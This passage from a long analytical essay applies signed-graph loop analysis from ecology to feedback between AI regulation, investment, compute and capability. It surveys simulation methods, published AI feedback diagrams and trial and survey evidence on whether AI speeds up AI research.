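In the second row, the new rule slows AI, which reduces the pressure for other rules. Some of those rules lapse, so total restriction rises by only a third of a unit. When rik is one, the other rules weaken by as much as the new rule adds. When rik is 1.5, they weaken by two units, and total restriction falls by one unit.

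AI can grow more slowly under less restriction than before because investment has cooled. With rik at 1.5, the investment loop would run away if restriction stayed fixed, so only regulation keeps it in check. Suppose capability growth settles lower by x. The upward push from the investment loop then falls by 1.5x, while the drag from capability growth's self-damping falls by only x. The remaining shortfall of 0.5x would slow growth further unless restriction eased by 0.5x. Any slower steady path therefore needs less restriction than the old one, because there is less investment to hold back. The new rule starts the slowdown, and the easing of other rules eventually stops it.

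The reversal takes time. If all the rates are per year, restriction first rises, as one would expect, and peaks at about 0.6 units above its old level after a year and a half. It is still 0.4 units above that level after three years and returns to it only after almost six. After ten years, it is less than halfway to its final level of one unit below. Anyone who checked three years after the rule came in would find that restriction had increased, the opposite of the long-run prediction.

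In this model, restriction never helps AI progress, because the direct effect of G on A is always negative. Someone who waited long enough might make a different mistake and conclude that restriction had helped, because they would see it and capability growth fall together.

In the last row, rik is 2.5 and the system is unstable, so the formula can't predict the effect of a new rule. It gives a rise of two in capability growth and three in restriction, which would mean that the rule sped AI up, but these numbers describe an equilibrium that the system moves away from. When rik is 1.9, the system is still stable, but the effect of the rule is twenty times as large as with no investment loop. A change that large would take the system well outside the range where straight lines are a good approximation.

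When a is negative, the reversal occurs with a much weaker investment loop. For example, if a is −0.5 and rik is 0.25, the system is stable, and the same rule lowers capability growth by four and total restriction by three.

### The same reversal in animals and brains

Ecologists know a version of this as the "hydra effect", in which killing more members of a species raises its average numbers. Cortez and Abrams (2016), in *Hydra effects in stable communities and their implications for system dynamics*, show that this can happen in a stable community only if holding the species at a fixed number would make the rest of the community unstable. The same logic applies to the last entry of the response table, where restriction responds in reverse only if A, R and K would run away with restriction held fixed.

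Neuroscientists have measured a reversal of this kind in mice. In the cortex, excitatory neurons stimulate each other and also stimulate inhibitory neurons, which reduce the excitatory neurons' firing. Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, used mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to blue light. They identified 56 inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex by blocking the connections between neurons with drugs and finding the ones that still fired more in the light. With the connections intact, 91% of these neurons fired less as the light grew brighter from zero, even though it was stimulating them directly. The excitatory neurons were also firing less, so the inhibitory neurons lost more stimulation from them than they gained from the light.

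The timing also resembles the AI example. Inhibitory firing rose for a few thousandths of a second before it fell below its starting level. Sanzeni and colleagues saw this brief rise as further evidence for the explanation, because inhibitory neurons have to fire more at first to quieten the others. With much stronger light, inhibitory firing went back up, because the excitatory neurons were by then so quiet that they no longer needed inhibition to keep them stable. If investment also generates less further investment when growth is slower, a large enough rule might raise total restriction where a small one lowers it.

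So the reversal occurs in real systems as well as in the algebra, although the mouse results aren't evidence that AI investment is strong enough to produce it. Seeing the reversal in AI policy also wouldn't prove that the investment loop runs away by itself. Wu and Miller (2026), in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*, studied models of several connected brain regions. They found that links to other regions can create the reversal in a region whose own excitatory neurons are stable, or remove it from a region where they aren't. The reversal depends on whether the whole system apart from the pushed variable would be unstable, including loops that run through other regions.

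Countries could correspond to the regions. If faster progress in one country spurs its rivals to invest, and their progress spurs it in turn, a new rule in that country might end with less restriction even though its own investment loop would have stabilized on its own. The response could also look normal in a country whose domestic loop is dangerously strong.

### One more arrow

The response table also depends on which arrows the graph leaves out. In the graph, restriction affects revenue only by slowing capability. But if a law required AI companies to hold a licence that only the largest could afford, fewer rivals could enter the market, and the incumbents' revenue might grow faster. We can represent this by adding a positive arrow of strength h from G to R. We would need evidence to know how often real rules have this effect, but the arrow is plausible enough to try.

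It creates a second path from G to A. The direct path still has a minus sign. The new one goes from restriction to revenue to compute spending to capability, and all its signs are plus. It also closes a new reinforcing loop, in which faster AI progress leads to more licensing, which brings incumbents more money for compute and so leads to faster progress. The response of capability growth to a push on restriction becomes

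A = (hik − gbc) / (D − phik)

The numerator now contains terms of opposite sign, so the minus in the table becomes a question mark. The new loop also brings the system closer to instability, which makes the denominator smaller.

For an example, let r be 0.5 and every other strength apart from h be one. The system is stable as long as h is below 1.5, and a unit push on restriction has these effects:

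| Licensing effect (h) | Capability growth | Revenue growth | Spending growth | Total restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.2 | +0.67 | +2.33 | +2.33 | +1.67 |

At h = 0.5, the rule still slows AI, though less than before. At 0.75, capability grows more slowly but the companies' revenue grows faster. At 1.2, the rule speeds up AI progress because the extra money for compute outweighs the direct effect of the restriction. In the previous reversal, a new rule slowed AI even though total restriction fell, whereas here AI speeds up even though total restriction rises.

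Besides capability, the one new arrow affects how revenue and compute spending respond to a push on G. Their responses now have the sign of ha − gr, which could also be positive or negative. The response of G to itself was already uncertain. The column for restriction therefore changes from three minuses and a question mark to four question marks, leaving us unsure of all the effects of regulation, which policymakers would care about most. The other twelve entries stay positive, so we are just as sure as before about the effects of subsidies and breakthroughs.

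A question mark means that the sign of the effect depends on the strengths of the links, and sometimes those strengths depend on each other. Yu and Sontag give the example of a substance that flows in at a constant rate, turns into a second substance and is then removed. Speeding up the conversion makes more of the second substance from each unit of the first, but it also leaves less of the first to convert. Signs alone would give a question mark for the effect on the second substance. But because a single reaction causes both changes, they always cancel, and the level of the second substance ends up the same.

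Measuring all the responses directly would remove the doubt, but researchers would have to push on every variable in turn and wait each time for the system to settle, which nobody could do with the AI economy. Dambacher and colleagues found only two published cases in which ecologists had taken such measurements in nature, one in the food web of an abandoned field and the other on a university lawn.

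A few observations can still be useful, because they can contradict a definite sign. Proverbio and colleagues point out that if a response table has a definite plus and an experiment finds a fall, the model is wrong whatever strengths are chosen. They use this to compare two models of how a protein carries a fat called ceramide between two membranes inside a cell. One model gives a definite minus for a particular response where the other gives a question mark, so an experiment that found a rise would rule out only the first.

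The two AI graphs differ in the same way. If AI revenue eventually grew faster after a lasting new rule than before it, and nothing else had changed, the graph without the licensing arrow would be wrong whatever the strengths of its arrows. Slower growth would be consistent with both graphs.

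## How sign predictions fare in simulations and field studies

When the signs alone don't determine a response, realistic link strengths might still produce the same direction almost every time, or each direction about half the time. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis repeatedly gave the links in food webs random but plausible strengths and calculated the effects of a lasting push. He found that even if ecologists knew each strength to within a factor of ten, they often couldn't predict whether a species would become more or less common, or which species would affect each other most.

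### Counting the terms that agree

Some responses are much less ambiguous than others. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2002), in *Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions*, proposed a way to grade them. The press formula gives each response as a sum of terms, some plus and some minus, and the *weighted prediction* measures how far they agree:

weighted prediction = |number of plus terms − number of minus terms| ÷ total number of terms

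A response's weight is one when all its terms agree and zero when they split evenly. In the five-variable plankton model mentioned earlier, one response has six plus terms and one minus term, so its weight is 5/7, or about 0.71. Another has two plus terms and one minus term, for a weight of about 0.33.

Dambacher and colleagues then tested the measure on eighteen signed graphs, half with five variables and half with ten. For each graph, they drew 5,000 sets of link strengths between 0.01 and 1 and compared the calculated responses with the predicted signs. They did this once with random self-damping and once with every variable damping itself at the maximum strength of one. When a prediction's weight was above 0.5, the predicted sign was generally right more than 90% of the time. Below 0.5, accuracy fell quickly. The same threshold worked for small and large graphs. The sizes of the responses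 were much harder to predict than their signs.

Many real food webs fall below the threshold. In Yodzis's model of Narragansett Bay, every weight was under 0.31 and the average was 0.10. In a model of an abandoned field, only four of 36 responses had a weight above zero, each 0.10. Dambacher and colleagues concluded that Yodzis's pessimism was justified for webs like these but not for every system.

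The original AI graph does well by this measure because every response has a weight of one except restriction's response to a push on itself. That response has the sign of abc − rik, which has one plus term and one minus term, so its weight is zero. If we add the licensing arrow, all four responses to a push on restriction have a weight of zero, including the response of capability growth, which has the sign of −gbc + hik.

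The score counts terms without regard to their size, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a rise and a fall are equally likely. *A Collection of Tools to Conduct Levins' Loop Analysis* (Dinno, 2024) describes equal weighting as an assumption for cases where the relative strengths of the links are unspecified. We have to assume something about those strengths to find the odds.

### Drawing strengths at random

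Ecologists including Raymond, Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues have used simulation to do this. RForge's *QPress* is a free software package that evaluates lasting pushes on signed graphs in this way. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random strength for every link and self-effect, keeping its sign.
2. Check whether the resulting system is stable, and discard the draw if it isn't.
3. Calculate how each variable responds to the push.
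4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often each variable rises or falls.

The second step is necessary because the press formula applies only to stable systems. But in the AI graph, the unstable draws include the cases people disagree about.

The unrestricted graph, in which every variable damps itself, is stable exactly when abc is larger than rik. If all six strengths come from the same distribution, either product is equally likely to be the larger, so half of the draws are unstable. The simulation discards that half, and in the other half all nine responses are positive. Cheaper credit for data centres would therefore lead to a higher steady rate of AI progress in 100% of the simulation's results. Anyone who saw only this figure wouldn't know that half of the original draws had no steady rate.

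Restriction stabilizes some of the runaway cases, but the filter still skews the count. The table below gives probabilities for the full AI graph, calculated exactly and then rounded, when all four variables damp themselves at strength one and link strengths are uniformly distributed.

| Range of link strengths | Draws where investment would run away if restriction were fixed | Draws discarded as unstable | Kept draws where a new rule raises total restriction |
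|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 19% | 81% |
| 0 to 3 | 64% | 40% | 60% |

Every row has the same signs and the same weighted prediction of zero. Only the range of strengths differs, and the signed graph doesn't show which range is right. The first row is in effect the second of Dambacher and colleagues' two set-ups. The paradoxical response looks impossible there only because three links of strength one or less can't outweigh self-damping of strength one.

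In the last row, abc is larger than rik in 36% of all draws, but in 60% of the draws the filter keeps. Every draw with a weak investment loop is stable, so the filter removes only draws with a strong one. The filter therefore makes the ordinary response look more common than it was among all draws. Cheaper credit speeds up AI progress in 100% of the kept draws in every row, even when the simulation has discarded two fifths of all draws.

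The licensing example is just as sensitive to assumptions about self-damping. If b and c are one and the links are drawn at random from zero to one, the direct slowing effect g is larger than the licensing effect hik in seven draws out of eight, because a product of three fractions is usually small. If b and c are also drawn from that range, the odds are even. These figures are from before the stability filter. The weight is zero in both cases, although the rule will probably slow AI in the first and we can't tell in the second.

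Koslicki and Novak (2017), in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, derived formulas for calculating the probability of predicting the wrong sign without thousands of random draws. Users still have to specify how uncertain each link's strength is.

### Other ways to filter the draws

The simplest improvement is to report how many draws were unstable. Chen and colleagues describe a test by Allesina and Pascual that starts with a stable food web, keeps its signs, and redraws its interaction strengths 100 times. The share of stable redraws indicates whether the web's stability comes from its pattern of signs or from particular strengths. For the AI graph, a table of responses could include the percentage of draws with no stable equilibrium.

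Some ecologists also use a second filter. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) requires each model to be both stable and *feasible*, meaning that every species has a positive population at equilibrium. Dropping the stability filter and keeping only the feasibility filter wouldn't bring back the runaway cases. In the earlier model of software and hardware, for example, the runaway cases have negative growth rates at equilibrium, so they fail both tests. Marcus, Turner and Bunin (2024) found a similar link in larger systems in *Extinctions as a vestige of instability*. If all the species help each other, and the two species in each pair do so equally, the system stops being feasible at the same point where it stops having a stable response to a lasting push.

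Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling*, question whether models should assume equilibrium at all. They point out that nobody can observe a stable equilibrium directly, and an ecosystem that is changing slowly can look settled. They propose keeping the models that match observations. For example, if rangers know that a park had between 200 and 600 dingoes over the past ten years, a model's dingo population must stay within those limits for ten years, but may crash or explode afterwards. Models chosen this way gave different population forecasts from models chosen for stability, and could lead to different conservation decisions.

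This approach seems better suited to AI. We could keep the models that reproduce recent growth in revenue, compute spending and capability, whether or not they are stable. This would require full equations and starting values, which a signed graph doesn't provide. It also might not settle the argument, since a few years of data could fit both stable and unstable models, but the forecasts would at least include both possibilities.

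### Larger graphs and rough measurements

The AI graph has only five arrows between its variables, but real food webs have many more. Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) studied real and simulated webs in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* and found that about 25 interactions between pairs of species were enough to make predictions very sensitive to errors in the strengths of those interactions. An AI graph with separate variables for the main developers, chip makers, power suppliers and governments could easily have that many.

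They also found that poor estimates of the strengths gave more reliable predictions, on average, than signs alone. This is encouraging for modeling AI, because rough numbers are much easier to obtain than precise ones. It also weakens the case for using only signs when some measurements exist, even if those measurements could be wrong by a large factor.

Some interaction strengths matter more than others. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) shows how to score each species by how much precise knowledge about it would improve a forecast. Iles and Novak (2016) found in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs* that a few strong links can matter most. Earlier simulations had drawn strengths from fixed distributions, and as webs grew, their accuracy fell towards 50%, no better than a coin flip. Iles and Novak instead derived the strengths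 from species' body sizes, which determine how fast animals eat and use energy. This produced many weak links and a few very strong ones.

They then introduced errors of up to a factor of ten and counted how often the predicted signs were still right. For a given number of species, predictions were more accurate in webs with more links. An indirect effect is small if any link in its path is weak, so when most links are weak, long paths with conflicting signs have little influence. Measuring only the strongest 5% of links accurately improved the predictions considerably. Predictions for large webs with relatively few links were still only slightly better than a coin flip.

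A detailed AI graph might also have a few dominant links, since a small number of companies account for much of the spending. But Iles and Novak's result depends on biological rules about body size. Without evidence of a similar pattern in AI, we can't assume that a bigger AI graph would be easier to predict.

### Tests on real communities

Simulations can show whether a prediction holds when the strengths of the links vary, but if the graph is wrong, every run will contain the same error. Field experiments test the graph too. Hulot and colleagues (2000) added nutrients to experimental enclosures containing a lake community. Simple food chains, with one variable for each feeding level, failed to predict the response, while a model that divided each level into groups by size and diet succeeded. Dambacher and colleagues cite this as a success for loop analysis, but it also shows that combining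 variables can make predictions fail. The AI graph treats all compute spending as one variable, although chips used to train new models and chips used to serve customers may affect progress very differently.

Iles and Novak cite Menge's analysis of experiments on eighteen rocky shores, where indirect effects accounted for 22% to 68% of the change in the community. Someone who looked only at the arrows leaving the species that the experimenters removed or added would therefore have missed much of the change.

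Roxburgh and Wilson (2000), whose study of a university lawn Dambacher and colleagues mention, tested stability instead. They grew seven of the lawn's species in boxes, alone and in every possible pair, to measure how strongly the species competed. A matrix of these measurements predicted that the mixture would be unstable, even though the seven included the six most abundant species on the lawn. The measured strengths may have been slightly wrong, or the lawn may not have been at equilibrium. Either way, a simulation that kept only stable draws would have discarded this matrix, even though it was based on actual measurements.

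Ecologists tested loop analysis on six food webs along the Kelian River in Borneo, which ranged from untouched rainforest to a human settlement and had between 12 and 15 groups of organisms and materials. They compared its predicted signs with those from a detailed simulation of individual organisms, set up using field data, rather than with changes observed in nature. On average, the two methods agreed on fewer than half of the signs, and agreement for individual groups ranged from 7% to 64%. Because there were three possible answers (a rise, a fall or no change), a score below half isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it would be a poor basis for policy. Most of the weighted predictions were below 0.5, which correctly indicated that the signs were unreliable.

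Sometimes researchers don't know what the disturbance was. Alexandridis, Bacher and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing perturbation responses with limited observations of biological communities*, studied the animals living on the bed of the Rance estuary in France, surveyed in 1976 and 1995. They used a signed graph to predict which groups would rise and fall together after a disturbance to each variable, and compared these patterns with the differences between sites. A close match suggested where the disturbance had entered the community. The groups this method picked out had traits consistent with known changes in the estuary. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the method tries many possible disturbances and keeps those that fit.

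### One AI economy

The algebra applies equally well to fish populations and data centres, and in both cases a low weight means that the predicted sign may be unreliable. The accuracy figures are harder to transfer. Dambacher and colleagues' 90%, for example, comes from stable systems with interaction strengths drawn from a particular range, and nobody knows whether the AI economy is such a system.

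Ecologists can also repeat an experiment in many ponds or boxes. *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, which examines the effects of fish on plankton, points out that one replicate can respond in the opposite direction to the one expected. Large variation between replicates can even make a real effect look like no effect on average. There is only one global AI industry, so if a prediction failed, we couldn't tell whether the graph was wrong or the outcome was unusual. Comparing countries wouldn't solve this, because they buy chips from the same suppliers and use many of the same models, and a strict rule in one may move investment to another. The method used in the Rance estuary assumes that the processes shaping each site act independently, which isn't true of national AI industries.

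Ecologists can estimate the strength of some links without an experiment. *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs* removed species one at a time from 600 simulated webs and found that simple formulas predicted the effects on other species well. The formulas needed only the total mass of the removed species, the total mass of the affected species, and the body mass of the removed species. AI researchers have no comparably simple way to estimate how much a given increase in compute will speed up progress.

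Even an accurate measurement could mislead if it came too early. Yodzis warned that short observations after a lasting push are not useful for estimating its long-term effects. In the earlier example of a new rule, the fall in total restriction took almost six years to show. An ecologist can keep a plot fenced for that long, but the AI industry would receive many other pushes over the same period.

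## Published diagrams of feedback in AI development

Nobody can test the AI graph on a second AI industry, so its arrows are based partly on the judgement of people who study the field. Several of them have published diagrams of the feedback loops they expect. The diagrams show which effects these people think exist and where they disagree about direction, but don't measure the effects.

### Forethought's three loops

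Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation, divides the ways AI could improve AI into three loops:

- In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data and other software, which produce better AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.
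- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

All three loops are reinforcing, but Forethought doesn't treat that as enough for acceleration. It puts the chance that a loop alone could sustain acceleration, assuming AI already does all the work in that loop, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

Growth accelerates only if a number called *r* is above one. This number is how many times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40 of output, *r* is one and growth stays at 1%. If they produce 80, *r* is two and growth rises to 2%.

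For software, Forethought cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. After adjusting for other kinds of progress and for limited computing power, it estimates 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its probability is close to even because of that range.

For chip technology, the starting estimate is about five. Forethought lowers it to three because thinking is only part of hardware research, then doubles it because better chips also allow more capable models. Forethought then lowers the estimate to about four because the easy improvements are made first, and lowers it again because current chip designs are nearing physical limits. The result is still above one, but it depends on several rough corrections.

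The probability for chip production is the highest and has the least data behind it. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an *r* of exactly one. Any improvement in robot technology would raise *r*, while scarce raw materials would lower it. Forethought expects innovation to overcome scarcity, as it has in the past.

The loops can also work together, so Forethought adds their *r* values to see whether the total exceeds one. It gives a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough on its own would already be 82.5%. The 75% figure fits Forethought's view that the loops tend to be strong or weak together. For example, all of them would be weak if extra intelligence did little for research.

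Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds time lags to the diagram. Training a new model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into use takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. The loop that involves building chip factories is therefore the slowest, but Forethought thinks it is the most likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so it says the overall chance of acceleration is lower than those figures.

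### A model of pausing AI

In June 2026, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues posted *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* on the forum LessWrong. Regulation is central to their model. System dynamics represents a system as *stocks*, which are amounts that build up, and *flows*, the rates at which stocks fill or drain.

The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, and feeds "Perception", which covers AI's current and possible future harms. Perception feeds "Response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. An arrow runs from Response back to Reality because regulation limits AI development.

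Several loops run through these layers. AI progress speeds itself up by providing better tools and attracting investment. It also causes harm, which leads to public grievance and then to regulation that slows it. More capable AI helps safety research, but safety research competes with capability research. AI progress also makes the economy more dependent on AI, which funds lobbying against a pause and so allows more progress.

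The model runs as a simulation, and users can change its settings and plot the results. But the team treats the output mainly as a consistency check. When a run looked implausible, they questioned its assumptions. A plausible curve is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, because the team's sense of what was plausible helped shape the curve. They haven't yet varied the settings systematically to see which results still hold.

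Their most precise result comes from a smaller model, in which a growing capacity faces a limiter that tries to catch up. These equations reproduce the behaviour they report:

change in capacity per year = u × (capacity − limiter)

change in limiter per year = v × (capacity − limiter)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap changes at (u − v) times its own size. If u is larger than v, the gap and the capacity grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If v is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off. All three cases have the same signed graph, so determining whether a pause works requires magnitudes, even in a model designed to study one.

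### Links that others add, omit or reverse

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, drew a diagram of how a country builds AI capacity under its own control. In the diagram, growth in AI capacity creates shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, which prompt investment in more supply after a delay. A rival's growing AI power also prompts the government to invest, which can start an arms race. Clancy and Naugle haven't simulated the diagram yet.

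The rival may also try to damage the country's AI industry. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A rival can respond to a country's progress by building more AI, which closes a reinforcing loop, or by sabotage, which closes a balancing loop.

They hypothesise that AI capacity will follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as resources run short. They drew the curve by hand, and it depends on their leaving out improvements in training efficiency, which are a large part of Forethought's software loop.

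A viral essay published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, a firm that analyses the economy, describes a feedback loop in words. In its imagined scenario, AI replaces office workers, who then spend less. Weak sales reduce companies' profit margins, so they invest more in AI to cut costs, and AI improves again. The essay calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", but in a signed graph it is a reinforcing loop with two minus signs, because AI capability lowers employment and weaker consumer spending raises AI investment.

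| Account | AI speeds up AI research | What increases compute | Role of government | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | yes | economic output or company revenue | not in the diagrams | no |
| Forethought | yes | AI and robots that design and build chips | not considered | no |
| WillPetillo and colleagues | yes | investment that AI progress attracts | slows AI | yes |
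| Clancy and Naugle | no | shortages and rivalry between states | builds up AI | not yet |
| Citrini Research | not in the loop | pressure on profit margins | not in the loop | no |

The link from revenue to AI spending is positive in the investment loop, where higher revenue leads to more spending, and negative in Citrini Research's loop, where lower revenue leads to more spending. Both could be true, because the first loop concerns companies that sell AI and the second concerns companies that buy it. A graph with one variable for "business revenue" would hide this difference.

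Retelling a feedback loop can change the sign of a link. Fortune (2026), reporting a rebuttal by the financial firm Citadel, describes companies that lay off workers to widen their margins and put the savings into AI. In the original essay, thin margins drive the investment, so the link between margins and AI investment has the opposite sign, although both versions sound like the same spiral. Citadel objected that the essay was wrong about basic macroeconomics and about how quickly people adopt new technology.

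The other conflict concerns government, which slows AI in the pausing model and builds it up in the sovereignty diagram. These are different policies, and a government can pursue both by restricting some uses of AI while finding electricity for data centres. The AI graph avoids the conflict by including only restriction, so it has no variable for state support.

Three of the five accounts agree that AI speeds up AI research, but they aren't fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Forethought's note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, and Halperin is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Levins's advice to compare several models works best when the modelers don't share the same assumptions.

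### Arrows that hide a stock

The system dynamics researcher George Richardson published a more basic criticism of such diagrams in 1986, and restates it in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* with the example of an epidemic. A typical diagram has an arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people, labelled to show that the two move in the same direction. But the infection rate is a flow that adds to the stock of sick people, so when the rate falls, the number of sick people keeps rising as long as there are new infections and nobody recovers.

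Chips work in the same way. Suppose a company starts with a million chips, retires 200,000 a year and cuts its spending on new ones. If the price of a chip stays the same, its purchases might look like this:

| Year | Chips bought | Chips retired | Chips owned at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,700,000 |

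Spending has halved by the third year, but the company has more chips than ever, because its stock shrinks only when it buys fewer chips than it retires. Someone who read a plus sign from spending to chips as "they rise and fall together" might wrongly conclude that the investment slump had already reduced the computing power available for research.

Under a more careful definition, the plus sign means that lower spending leaves the company with fewer chips *than it would otherwise have had*. Richardson accepts this wording but thinks it hides the real problem, because readers still need to know which variable is the stock. He also argues that every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, so the problem affects nearly every diagram. His remedies include drawing boxes around the stocks, or showing stocks and flows as tubs and pipes. Cunningham and colleagues cite his 1986 paper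 and use a separate symbol wherever a flow accumulates into a stock.

In the AI graph, K is the *growth rate* of compute spending. If that rate drops from 50% to 20% a year, K falls but spending still rises. Even if spending itself then falls, the number of chips can still rise. A headline about a "fall in AI investment" could refer to a fall in K or in spending.

### Why counting loops settles nothing

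Counting the loops in a diagram doesn't show whether the reinforcing loops outweigh the balancing ones, because loops can differ in strength. Suppose a diagram has three reinforcing loops and one balancing loop, all acting on a single variable without delay. If each reinforcing loop has a strength of 0.2 and the balancing loop has a strength of 1, a disturbance changes at 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 times its own size per year, so it dies away. If each reinforcing loop has a strength of 0.4 instead, the total is +0.2 and the disturbance grows.

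The number of loops also depends on how finely a diagram divides the process. Forethought could split its software loop into separate loops for training algorithms, synthetic data and post-training improvements, or merge its three existing loops into one called "AI improves AI", and neither change would affect how fast AI progresses.

Different loops can dominate at different times, even in a fixed diagram. In *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, Richardson (1984) found that people talked about dominance intuitively but lacked a precise way to detect it. He defined the polarity of a simple loop as the sign of the change in a stock's inflow when the stock increases slightly. In an epidemic among N people, where x are sick and the rest can still catch the disease, new infections are proportional to x(N − x). The slope of that expression, N − 2x, is positive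 until half the population is sick and negative afterwards, so dominance passes from the reinforcing loop to the balancing one while every arrow keeps its sign.

### Finding missing links and stating disagreements

Diagrams can be useful without numbers. In *Bridging the Divide*, Clancy and Zaini argue that such diagrams share most of their foundations with simulations, including feedback, accumulation and delay. The main difference is that people work through a diagram's relationships in their heads. Clancy and Zaini acknowledge that people can confuse stocks with flows when they do this, and may overuse diagrams because diagrams are so easy to make.

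WillPetillo and colleagues found that drawing and specifying their model exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed. They also argue that anyone who dislikes its output has to look for the missing or mistaken link responsible. Their lobbying loop, for example, would add the missing arrow from revenue to restriction, with a minus sign. If its strength is q, the response of restriction to a lasting push on capability becomes

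G = c(pb − qr) / D, where D = d(abc − rik) + gc(pb − qr)

The term pb represents the pressure for rules that AI progress creates directly, and qr represents the lobbying that AI revenue pays for. If the lobbying is stronger than the pressure, a breakthrough leads to less restriction. For example, if r is 0.5, q is 2.5 and every other strength is one, the system is stable, and a unit push on capability raises capability growth by four units and lowers restriction by one.

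With this arrow, all four entries in restriction's row of the response table are question marks. If the system is stable and capability growth damps itself, the other twelve keep their signs, so a new rule still slows AI. The licensing arrow, by contrast, made only the effects of a new rule uncertain. Two people who disagree about whether the next breakthrough will bring tighter rules can use the formula to see why they disagree, which may be over whether public pressure or lobbying is stronger.

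## Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

Trials, surveys and company records now give direct evidence on how AI affects AI research. This evidence bears on two separate questions. The first is whether help from AI raises the output of AI researchers, which is a link in the graph. The second is whether that help is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, which determines the sign of capability's effect on itself.

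The AI graph has no separate variable for research, so both answers are part of the effect of A on itself. This self-effect is *s* − β, where *s* is the part that comes from AI's help and β, as before, is the part that comes from diminishing returns. A positive link means only that *s* is above zero. If β is 1 and *s* is 0.3, AI speeds up research but the self-effect is still −0.7. With outside inputs growing as before, capability growth settles at 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times its rate without AI's help. If *s* is 0.8, it settles at five times that rate, although the self-effect is still negative, at −0.2.

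### Trials with programmers

In the best-known experiment, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which the non-profit organisation METR ran with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

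That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% for the 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take AI away for half of their tasks, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the data left out tasks that AI would have sped up tenfold. Other participants ran several AI agents at once, which made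 it hard to tell how long each task took.

The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they don't establish how large the gain is. They also measured work on open-source software, which is only part of what an AI researcher does.

### What workers report

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked in three different ways how much AI had raised the *value* of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked about *speed*, the median answer was 3 times.

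An example adapted from the survey report shows how a large speed-up can add little value. Someone spends 36 hours of a working week on their usual tasks and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. But if the website hardly matters to the project, the week's work is worth about the same as it would have been without AI.

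Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

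The highest well-known figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model. In it, Anthropic reports that technical staff it surveyed put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the public couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by this or how carefully it had run the survey.

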